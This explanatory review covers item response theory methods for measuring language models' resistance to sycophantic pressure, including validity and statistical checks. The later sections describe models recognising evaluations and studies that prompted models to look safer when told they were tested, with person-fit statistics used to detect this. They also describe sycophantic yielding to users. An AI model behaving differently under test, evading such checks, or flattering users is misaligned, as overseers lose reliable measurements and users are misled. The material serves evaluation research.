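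PSN-IRT also reports single values without margins of error. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds approximate uncertainty to the final layers of the trained networks and checks it against held-out replies.

### Models that resemble one another

Standard error formulas assume that test-takers respond independently, but variants of one language model share training data and often weights. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, 36 came from Alibaba, and five developers supplied 100 of them. Two of the entries they queried through an API appeared to be the same model under different names.

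The cost of this dependence can be large. If n models come from families of m, and the replies of two family members to an item correlate at ρ after allowing for resistance, the sample is worth about this many independent models:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 100 models in ten families of ten and a within-family correlation of ρ = 0.5, the effective number of independent models is about 18. The smallest possible standard error of an item's difficulty rises from 0.20 to 0.47 logits, but ordinary software would still report 0.20 because it treats all 100 models as independent.

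Paquin and Jain found that their 1,000 leaderboard models included only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of base family and size. They consider this redundancy harmless for item parameters, but they also report model statistics with duplicates removed. Their view is reasonable if fine-tuned variants behave quite differently. In the extreme case where all variants of the same base family and size answered identically, the standard errors of the difficulties would be about 4.5 times as large as they appeared.

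Researchers can remove near-duplicate models before fitting. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses 114 models, chosen so that no two had patterns of correct answers correlated at 0.8 or more. This removes copies but leaves weaker similarities within model families. Researchers can estimate how much those similarities affect the results by resampling whole families instead of single models and refitting each time, though ten families would give only a rough answer.

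### Thirteen wordings of one question

Items can also depend on one another. *Markov Network for Modeling Local Item Dependence in Cognitively Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017) distinguishes two causes. Underlying dependence comes from a trait that the response model leaves out, and surface dependence comes from items that are very similar in content or location. Thirteen pressure wordings of one question could have both kinds, because they share most of their text and all depend on whether the language model can work out the answer. In the 13-tactic experiment, yielding on hard puzzles differed by about 2.7 logits between those that models could solve and those they couldn't.

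A testlet is a group of items that belong together, such as the questions about one reading passage in the SAT, a US college admissions test. *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (2013) traces testlet models to Bradlow, Wainer and Wang, who added a random effect for each test-taker and testlet in 1999. For a pressure benchmark, the equation could be:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ + γ − b)

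Here γ is how much better or worse a language model resists pressure on that question than expected from its general resistance. It is the same for all 13 wordings and averages zero across questions.

Suppose a benchmark has 20 questions with 13 wordings each. All 260 items have a discrimination of 1, a model holds about half the time, and γ has a standard deviation of 1. If a researcher ignores the testlets, the standard error of the model's resistance is 2/√260, or 0.12. The correct figure is about:

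√((1 + 4/13) / 20) = 0.26

The 260 items provide only about as much information as 61 independent ones. If they were treated as independent, two models that differ by 0.4 logits would appear to be 2.3 standard errors apart, which usually counts as significant, but the real figure is 1.1. Adding more wordings of the same questions could never reduce the standard error below 0.22, whereas 260 different questions with one wording each would reduce it to 0.14. Comparing tactics still requires several wordings, but they add little to the measurement of overall resistance.

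The researcher must know in advance which items belong together, as *A Doubly Latent Space Joint Model for Local Item and Person Dependence* (2016) notes. This is easy for 13 wordings of one question but harder for questions that happen to draw on the same obscure fact.

Residual correlations can reveal such groups. If a fitted model predicts a 70% chance of holding, the residual is 0.3 when the language model holds and −0.7 when it yields. The statistic Q3, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen introduced in 1984, is the correlation between two items' residuals across all test-takers. It should be close to zero if the items are locally independent. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a related test for AI benchmarks, of whether allowing an extra correlation between two items would improve the fit.

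With 12 models, Q3 varies by about 0.3 through chance alone, so a fixed cutoff such as 0.2 would flag many independent pairs. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) sets the cutoff by simulation. It applies the check to grading criteria, treating the 48 judged replies to each prompt as test-takers. It simulates verdicts that satisfy local independence exactly, fits them in the same way as the real ones, and flags only the real pairs whose absolute Q3 exceeds the 95th percentile of the simulated values. Even with this cutoff, about 1,700 of the 33,670 pairs in a benchmark of 260 independent items would be flagged by chance. A cluster of flags within one question is therefore much better evidence of dependence than a single flag.

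### Difficulties depend on which models took the test

In their tutorial, Lalor and colleagues call ordinary item response theory "populational" because one AI system's estimated ability depends on the abilities of the others in the sample. An exam board can define its population, such as this year's school leavers, but according to the tutorial, the population of AI systems is often too volatile or arbitrary to define. A new training method could make one item easy for every later model while other items stay as hard as before, and shifting the whole scale would not correct for that.

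The tutorial warns of circularity when testers select items adversarially. Suppose two equally resistant models, A and B, each hold firm on half of 1,000 equally hard items. To make the benchmark tougher, a designer keeps only the 500 items on which A yielded. On the stored replies, A now holds firm on 0% and B on about 50%, if their failures are unrelated. If A yielded by chance, it would return to 50% on fresh replies. If it yielded because of its particular weaknesses, it and its close relatives would keep scoring badly. The items would then look very hard in a calibration based mostly on A's relatives, but ordinary in one based mostly on B's.

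To avoid this, a designer can select items with one set of models and calibrate them with a second set from different developers. The designer should also list the calibration models when publishing the item parameters.

### Wrong answer keys and judge errors

A wrong answer key reverses the meaning of a pressure item. The user's claim is marked false but is true, so a model that correctly accepts it scores 0 and one that keeps its original answer scores 1. If more capable models are better at recognising that the claim is true, the chance of "holding" falls as ability rises. The 2PL model normally restricts discrimination to positive values, so it will represent such an item as very hard or barely discriminating.

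Land and Bikel turned this pattern into a detector. They tested their 114 models on 20,986 multiple-choice and preference items from seven benchmarks and used the same four-parameter curve as PSN-IRT. They first estimated each model's ability from items that agreed with the overall ranking. With the abilities fixed, they fitted each item twice, once with the upper limit d at 1 and once with it at 0, and compared the average log-likelihoods:

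Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

With d = 0 the curve falls as ability rises, so a positive Δℓ suggests that stronger models choose the official answer less often than weaker ones. Of the 200 items with the highest Δℓ, 95% were mislabelled. Of all items with a positive Δℓ, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. An ordinary 2PL fit is still useful, since 72.5% of the 200 items with the lowest discrimination were mislabelled.

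These percentages may make the detector look somewhat better than it is. The labels for the check came from GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong models, and the detector also looks for disagreement by strong models. Neither the check nor the detector would catch an error that all strong models share.

Many of the wrong labels came from older datasets that benchmark designers had copied without checking, and a pressure benchmark that borrows its questions could have the same problem. But on a pressure benchmark, a person should read the flagged items before anyone deletes them. If more capable models really are easier to mislead with a sophisticated argument, correctly labelled items that reveal this will have the same falling curve as mislabelled ones.

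Random judge errors distort resistance estimates most near the top of the scale. Suppose a judge records 5% of holds as yields, and all items have b = 0 and a = 1. A model with a true resistance of 0 would appear to have −0.1, one with 3 would appear to have 2.3, and one with 5 would appear to have 2.8, so the two-logit gap between the strongest two would shrink to about 0.6. An upper limit of d = 0.95 would describe these data correctly, but estimating it requires models that almost never yield.

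Lenient judges instead raise the bottom of the curve. HarmBench was the only safety benchmark on which a guessing parameter improved the fit by one standard criterion, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that lenient grading of some items may explain this. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the judge itself, partly by checking whether its measurements stay stable when its prompt wording changes.

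### Checks before publishing a calibration

The most useful check is to simulate from one's own fitted model. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) did this with language models that grade students' answers. A pressure study could follow the same steps:

1. Take the estimated resistances and item parameters as the truth, and calculate each model's chance of holding on each item.
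2. Draw an artificial table of ones and zeros from those chances, with the same empty cells as the real table.
3. Refit the table with the same software and priors, and convert the result to the original scale.
4. Repeat this about 100 times and record how far the estimates fall from the values that generated the data.

If the difficulty estimates have errors of 0.6 logits, they can't support a claim that two tactics differ by 0.3 logits. The 25 most discriminating items shouldn't be recommended as a short test if repeating the estimation gives a different 25 each time.

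Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient, because the artificial data satisfy all the assumptions of the fitted model. A stricter check would add random variation shared by related language models and by wordings of the same question, then fit the usual model, which ignores it. Comparing the spread of the resulting estimates with the reported standard errors would show how much too small those errors are.

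Some data errors can be caught before fitting the IRT model. Bulut found the two corrupted result files by recalculating each run's success rate from its individual results and comparing it with the published rate. One file marked every task as a failure, although the run's published success rate was 69.6%. The other marked 89.8% of tasks as failures, although the published rate was 52.8%.

After fitting, researchers should look for signs that the software failed. On several safety benchmarks, the four-parameter model fitted worse than the three-parameter model. The three-parameter model is a special case of the four-parameter model, so this could not have happened if the software had found the best values. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* also checks how well its curves match the data, and notes that two earlier calibrations of language-model benchmarks reported no such checks.

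The last test is to hold out one developer's models at a time, as when checking a link. Researchers estimate the item parameters without those models, then use a small sample of the models' replies to predict the rest. If the predictions are no more accurate than those based on each item's average hold rate, the calibration isn't ready for models from a new developer.

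## What a resistance score can be taken to mean

If a pressure scale passes all these checks and places a language model at a resistance of 2, that score predicts how often the model will resist pressure on similar items under similar conditions. A good fit does not establish that an internal trait of resistance explains the model's behavior, that a logit represents the same amount of resistance everywhere on the scale, that a higher score is better, or that the model will behave with users as it did on the test. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook concludes by calling validity "the hard part", because no purely statistical procedure can show that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure.

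### A summary of differences or a cause of behaviour

In 2003, the psychologists Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden examined what a latent variable such as θ can explain. Response models treat it as the common cause of the answers. When many people each take a test once, the data can support the claim that variation in the trait between people explains variation in their answers, but not that the trait causes the answers within any one person. In 2004, Peter Molenaar showed mathematically that the pattern of differences between people matches the pattern of changes within one person only if everyone follows the same statistical laws and those laws don't change over time. Psychological processes rarely meet both conditions.

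Faster typists, for example, tend to make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, but a person who speeds up makes more. Resistance could work the same way. If some developers train more heavily against sycophancy, their models may be better at resisting both bare disputes and claims of authority, and a single θ would fit well. Even then, an instruction that makes one model better at resisting disputes might not help it resist claims of authority.

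Researchers can study changes within a language model more easily than within a person because they can alter its internal activity directly. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged four small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In one experiment, Lee made Qwen3-4B answer without reasoning and pushed its activity in a direction associated with keeping right answers. The rate at which it abandoned right answers fell from 6.1% to 0%, but the rate at which it corrected wrong ones also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. A single tendency to change answers seems to have driven both behaviours. The same method had little effect on Qwen3-8B, and no more effect than a random push on OLMo-2 7B.

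Two models with the same score can also behave differently. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared all 8,911 pairs among 134 models. In 41 pairs, a 40-item test couldn't distinguish the two models on any of the eight safety benchmarks, but their results differed on a median of 1,052 of about 5,000 individual items. Some of these differences are ordinary variation between runs. Still, it is safer to read θ as a model's position among the tested models than as an explanation of why it resisted.

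### Whether resistance is a quantity

The psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that psychometricians assume the attributes they study are quantities, when they ought to test this. Length is a quantity because lengths can be added together. We would need empirical evidence that resistance has a similar structure, and a well-fitting response model isn't enough to show it. Resistance scores might only rank language models, as the Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness.

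A simple rewriting of the Rasch model shows why fit can't settle the matter. Let ξ = exp(θ) and β = exp(b). Then:

P(hold) = ξ / (ξ + β)

This equation makes the same predictions as the original. Suppose three successive versions of a language model have resistances of 0, 1 and 2 logits, so that each update brought the same improvement on the logit scale. On the ξ scale they are at 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and the second improvement is 2.7 times as large as the first. No set of replies can show which description is right. The versions have the same order on both scales, and each update multiplies the odds of holding by 2.7 on either one, but whether progress is steady or accelerating depends on the scale used.

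Michell also pointed to a paradox in the Rasch model, which infers the distances between items from randomness in the answers. If test-takers made no random errors, each would hold on every item below their level and yield on every item above it, and the data would show only an order. Better measurement would therefore remove the evidence that the trait is a quantity. The paradox is concrete for language models because the tester sets part of the randomness by choosing the temperature.

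Borsboom and Mellenbergh replied in 2004 that a response model does contain a testable hypothesis about quantity. The test is indirect, since it also depends on assumptions such as local independence, but scientists generally test several hypotheses together. Others regard the Rasch model as a probabilistic form of conjoint measurement, whose cancellation conditions would provide a more direct test. A more practical reply is that a score can predict behaviour whether or not it measures a quantity. This supports using θ to rank models or predict hold rates, but it doesn't justify saying that one update improved resistance twice as much as another.

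### Equal hold rates, different scores

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every benchmark score assumes a theory of capability, which evaluators rarely state. A percentage score treats capability as average performance, with every question weighted equally. Item response theory treats it as a hidden parameter that generates the answers, so under 2PL, two models with the same accuracy can receive different scores.

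Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight tasks, and the two approaches mostly ranked the models alike. In their example of a disagreement, one Qwen model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but its estimated ability was lower on the sarcasm task because the questions were easier. Adjusting for difficulty in this way is a merit of item response theory, and it also makes scores on a gentle and a harsh benchmark comparable.

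It is less clear who is right when two models answer the same items. Suppose ten sharp items have a discrimination of 2 and ten blunt items have a discrimination of 0.5, all with a difficulty of 0:

| | Sharp items held | Blunt items held | Total | Rasch estimate | 2PL estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 12 of 20 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 12 of 20 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

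The 2PL model gives a hold on a sharp item four times the weight of a hold on a blunt one. If its curves are correct, this is sensible, because a blunt item says little about resistance and model B may simply have been lucky. (The gap of 0.3 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.45 anyway.)

Now suppose there are 100 items of each kind and the models hold at the same rates. The estimates stay the same, but model B holds on 70 blunt items where the fitted curve predicts about 51, and luck no longer explains the difference. Model B is good at something that barely affects its score. If the blunt items are pleas to break a safety rule, a hospital that expects many such pleas should prefer model B, even though model A has the higher score. Items with high discrimination are the ones that best separate the calibration models, and they aren't necessarily the ones where a failure does the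 most harm.

The choice between more detailed theories of capability also affects the diagnosis. Jo and Wilson fitted two statistical models that divide capability into separate skills. In one, weak social reasoning explained failures on movie recommendations. In the other, which included world knowledge as a skill, weak world knowledge explained many of the same failures. They recommend that evaluators state what a higher score means and check whether their conclusions hold under other plausible theories. For a pressure scale, evaluators could at minimum publish each model's hold rate next to its θ and explain any pair of models that the two measures rank differently.

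### When a model should change its answer

A model can get a high resistance score by never changing its mind, even when an objection would have led it to find its own mistake. Lee calculates the net effect of an objection without evidence as:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Here a is the model's accuracy before the objection, c is the share of wrong answers it corrects, and k is the share of right answers it abandons. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with two limits on the length of its reply to the objection:

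| Reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points (not significant) |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

A benchmark that counts only abandoned right answers would score the model as worse with longer replies. But by Lee's formula, the objection helps whenever accuracy before the objection was below c / (c + k), which is 76% for the longer replies. The model's accuracy was 66%, so the objection helped.

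The objection may not have caused those corrections. The model had to give its first answer without reasoning, so the second turn was its first chance to reason, and the experiment had no neutral follow-up for comparison. Because the objection contained no evidence, the corrections show that the model can recheck its work but don't show whether it can recognise a good argument.

A paired test would measure that ability. Each model would face unsupported pressure to abandon a right answer and, in otherwise similar conversations, a valid reason to abandon a wrong one. Three imaginary models show what the second half adds:

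| | Yields to a false claim | Accepts a valid correction | Resistance | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn model | 2% | 5% | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Discerning model | 5% | 90% | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| Compliant model | 80% | 95% | −1.4 | 1.6 |

Resistance is the log odds of a model keeping its answer against the false claim. Discernment, which measures how well a model separates good reasons from bad ones, is the log odds of accepting the valid correction minus the log odds of yielding to the false claim. The stubborn model has the highest resistance of the three and the lowest discernment. The two-sided response model would penalise its stubbornness only if the test included items on which the user is right.

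He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, built a benchmark close to this design. It presents each of 300 questions in six versions. One is neutral, two add a user who pushes either the right answer or a wrong one, and two add a passage that supports either the correct answer or a different one. The sixth combines the wrong push with the conflicting passage. Since the original answer, the user's answer and the passage's answer all differ, the reply shows whether the model kept its original answer, followed the user or used the passage. In one comparison, an unmodified model used the passage 44.0% of the time and followed the user 22.5% of the time.

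But He and colleagues deliberately made the conflicting passages false, and their scoring treats accepting them as correct. A model that rightly trusts its own knowledge over a false passage counts as stubborn. The benchmark therefore measures how closely a model follows supplied text. Testing whether a model accepts valid corrections would require true passages.

A model that rarely accepts false claims won't necessarily accept true ones. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) found that audio models that rarely gave in to misleading users still differed substantially in how readily they accepted accurate corrections. Reducing sycophancy can also make a model worse at conversations that call for validation. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a prompt that emphasised facts, its sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, but its failures in those conversations rose from 0.9% to 15.5%.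 This trade-off isn't inevitable, since a different prompt reduced sycophancy failures to 8.2% and validation failures to zero.

### Response patterns that don't fit the score

A resistance score is also misleading if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The copies classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from six groups of conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. None of the six was a sycophancy benchmark, and a model that can recognise a test won't necessarily change its behaviour. Still, a scripted user who repeats the same objection word for word is probably easy to recognise as part of a test.

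Person-fit statistics can detect some kinds of distortion. They measure how well one test-taker's pattern of answers matches what the response model predicts at its estimated resistance. A common one, l_z, starts from the log-likelihood of the pattern:

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

l_z = (l − expected l) / standard deviation of l

Here x is 1 if the language model held on an item and 0 if it yielded, and P is its predicted chance of holding. Suppose P is 0.9 for each of ten easy items and 0.1 for each of ten hard ones. If the model holds on nine easy items and one hard one, l_z is 0. If it holds on six easy items and four hard ones, its total is still ten, but l_z is −4.5, which means the pattern is very improbable for an honest test-taker at that level.

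Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on 196 harmful requests from HarmBench. They used system prompts to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, which made the models look safer than usual. The instruction applied to every request (uniform distortion), only to the category on which the model was weakest (targeted), or only when a trigger phrase appeared (triggered). They set the cutoff for l_z to flag 10% of 171 undistorted models.

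At that false-alarm rate, person fit flagged 28 of 31 targeted runs (90%) and 29 of 30 triggered runs (97%), but only 11 of 31 uniform runs (35%). Uniform distortion is hard to detect because it raises the whole profile, by a median of 1.69 logits, so the result looks like an ordinary but more cautious model. Comparing a new 40-item estimate with the model's earlier one caught 84% of the uniform runs. Together, the two methods caught 94% to 97% of runs of each kind.

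These results cover only distortion produced by a prompt. A model that had learned to evade such checks might be much harder to catch. The historical comparison works only if the model answered the earlier test honestly, because a model that distorted both tests in the same way would show no shift. An auditor who flags a model when either method raises an alarm will have a false-alarm rate of at least 10%, the rate for person fit alone. If 10 of 1,000 models distort their answers, a 10% rate means about 99 false alarms and at most ten true ones.

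A poor fit can also have innocent causes. A model that is unusually susceptible to flattery would produce an improbable pattern on a pressure scale, and so would a judge that scores one model wrongly because of its style. A flag is a good reason to read the transcripts, but it doesn't prove that the model behaved differently because of the test.

### Predicting behaviour in real conversations

Before using resistance scores in release decisions, a developer should know whether the scores predict how often models yield to actual users. Nobody appears to have tested this for an item response scale of sycophancy, but some developers have published related evidence.

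OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic. The score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less among paying ones. The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one comparison between two very different models, and a fairly crude test could have got the direction right. It is also weak evidence about benchmarks whose messages don't resemble real traffic.

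User approval can't replace a measure of sycophancy, because users may like a model for giving in to them. In 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o after positive evaluations and user trials, despite expert testers' misgivings, and then withdrew it because it was too sycophantic. At the time, the company had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures sycophancy in real use. An automatic grader examined about 38,000 conversations in which people sought personal advice and found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Part of this gap may come from the grading, because one criterion was whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, which it could fail only if the user challenged it. The study doesn't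 compare these rates with scores on a pressure benchmark. Doing so for many models would test whether the scores predict sycophancy in real use.

Williams and colleagues offer a method for such a test. They took past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used the results to forecast how often it would misbehave after release. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That figure overstates how well the method predicts change, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and a forecast can reflect that without predicting how a new model will differ from the last. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming no change, and one forecast was 21 times too low. But they were more accurate than that assumption for eight of the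 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

OpenAI has used the method in the GPT-5.5 system card to estimate rates of disallowed content. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) list 19 categories in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, including emotional reliance but not sycophancy. They repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Within a category, the ranking of OpenAI's models on WildChat had an average correlation of 0.57 with their ranking in real use. Outside researchers could therefore roughly check a pressure scale by finding WildChat conversations in which a user disputes a correct answer, having each calibrated model write the next reply, and seeing whether θ predicts which models yield.

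### Human judgement, system prompts and updates

A resistance score should also match people's judgments of what counts as yielding. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), people who rated 73 replies for sycophancy agreed moderately well, with an average kappa of 0.58. Gupta and colleagues cite a concern that researchers typically don't check automated sycophancy judges against human perception. A release decision needs more than agreement on single replies. People who know the right answers would also have to read anonymized transcripts from several models and rank the models in roughly the same order as the scale does.

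A model's resistance score may change when the prompt does. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a factual prompt raised GPT-6 Astra's log odds of passing by about 2.5 logits, more than the gap of about 1.6 between the best and worst of their eight models under the baseline prompt. The factual prompt raised GPT-5.6 Sol's log odds by about 2.7 logits, so the gap between these two models changed much less than either model's log odds.

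Prompts don't always have such large effects. When Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, the rate at which it abandoned right answers fell only from 7.9% to 7.3%. The type of request also matters. *Pander Score* (2026) measured how far 18 models shift their stated beliefs towards the user's, and all of them went along with doubtful claims much more readily when the user gave an instruction than in ordinary conversation. A developer who uses a resistance score in a release decision should therefore measure it with the system prompt and the kinds of request that the released model will face.

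A score also stops being evidence about a product if the developer replaces the model behind it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a way to detect this by comparing new replies with stored ones. They repeated 500 items on a set of models available online and correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models from their replies. If new replies differ from the stored ones more than replies usually vary between runs, anyone relying on the old score should measure the model's resistance again.
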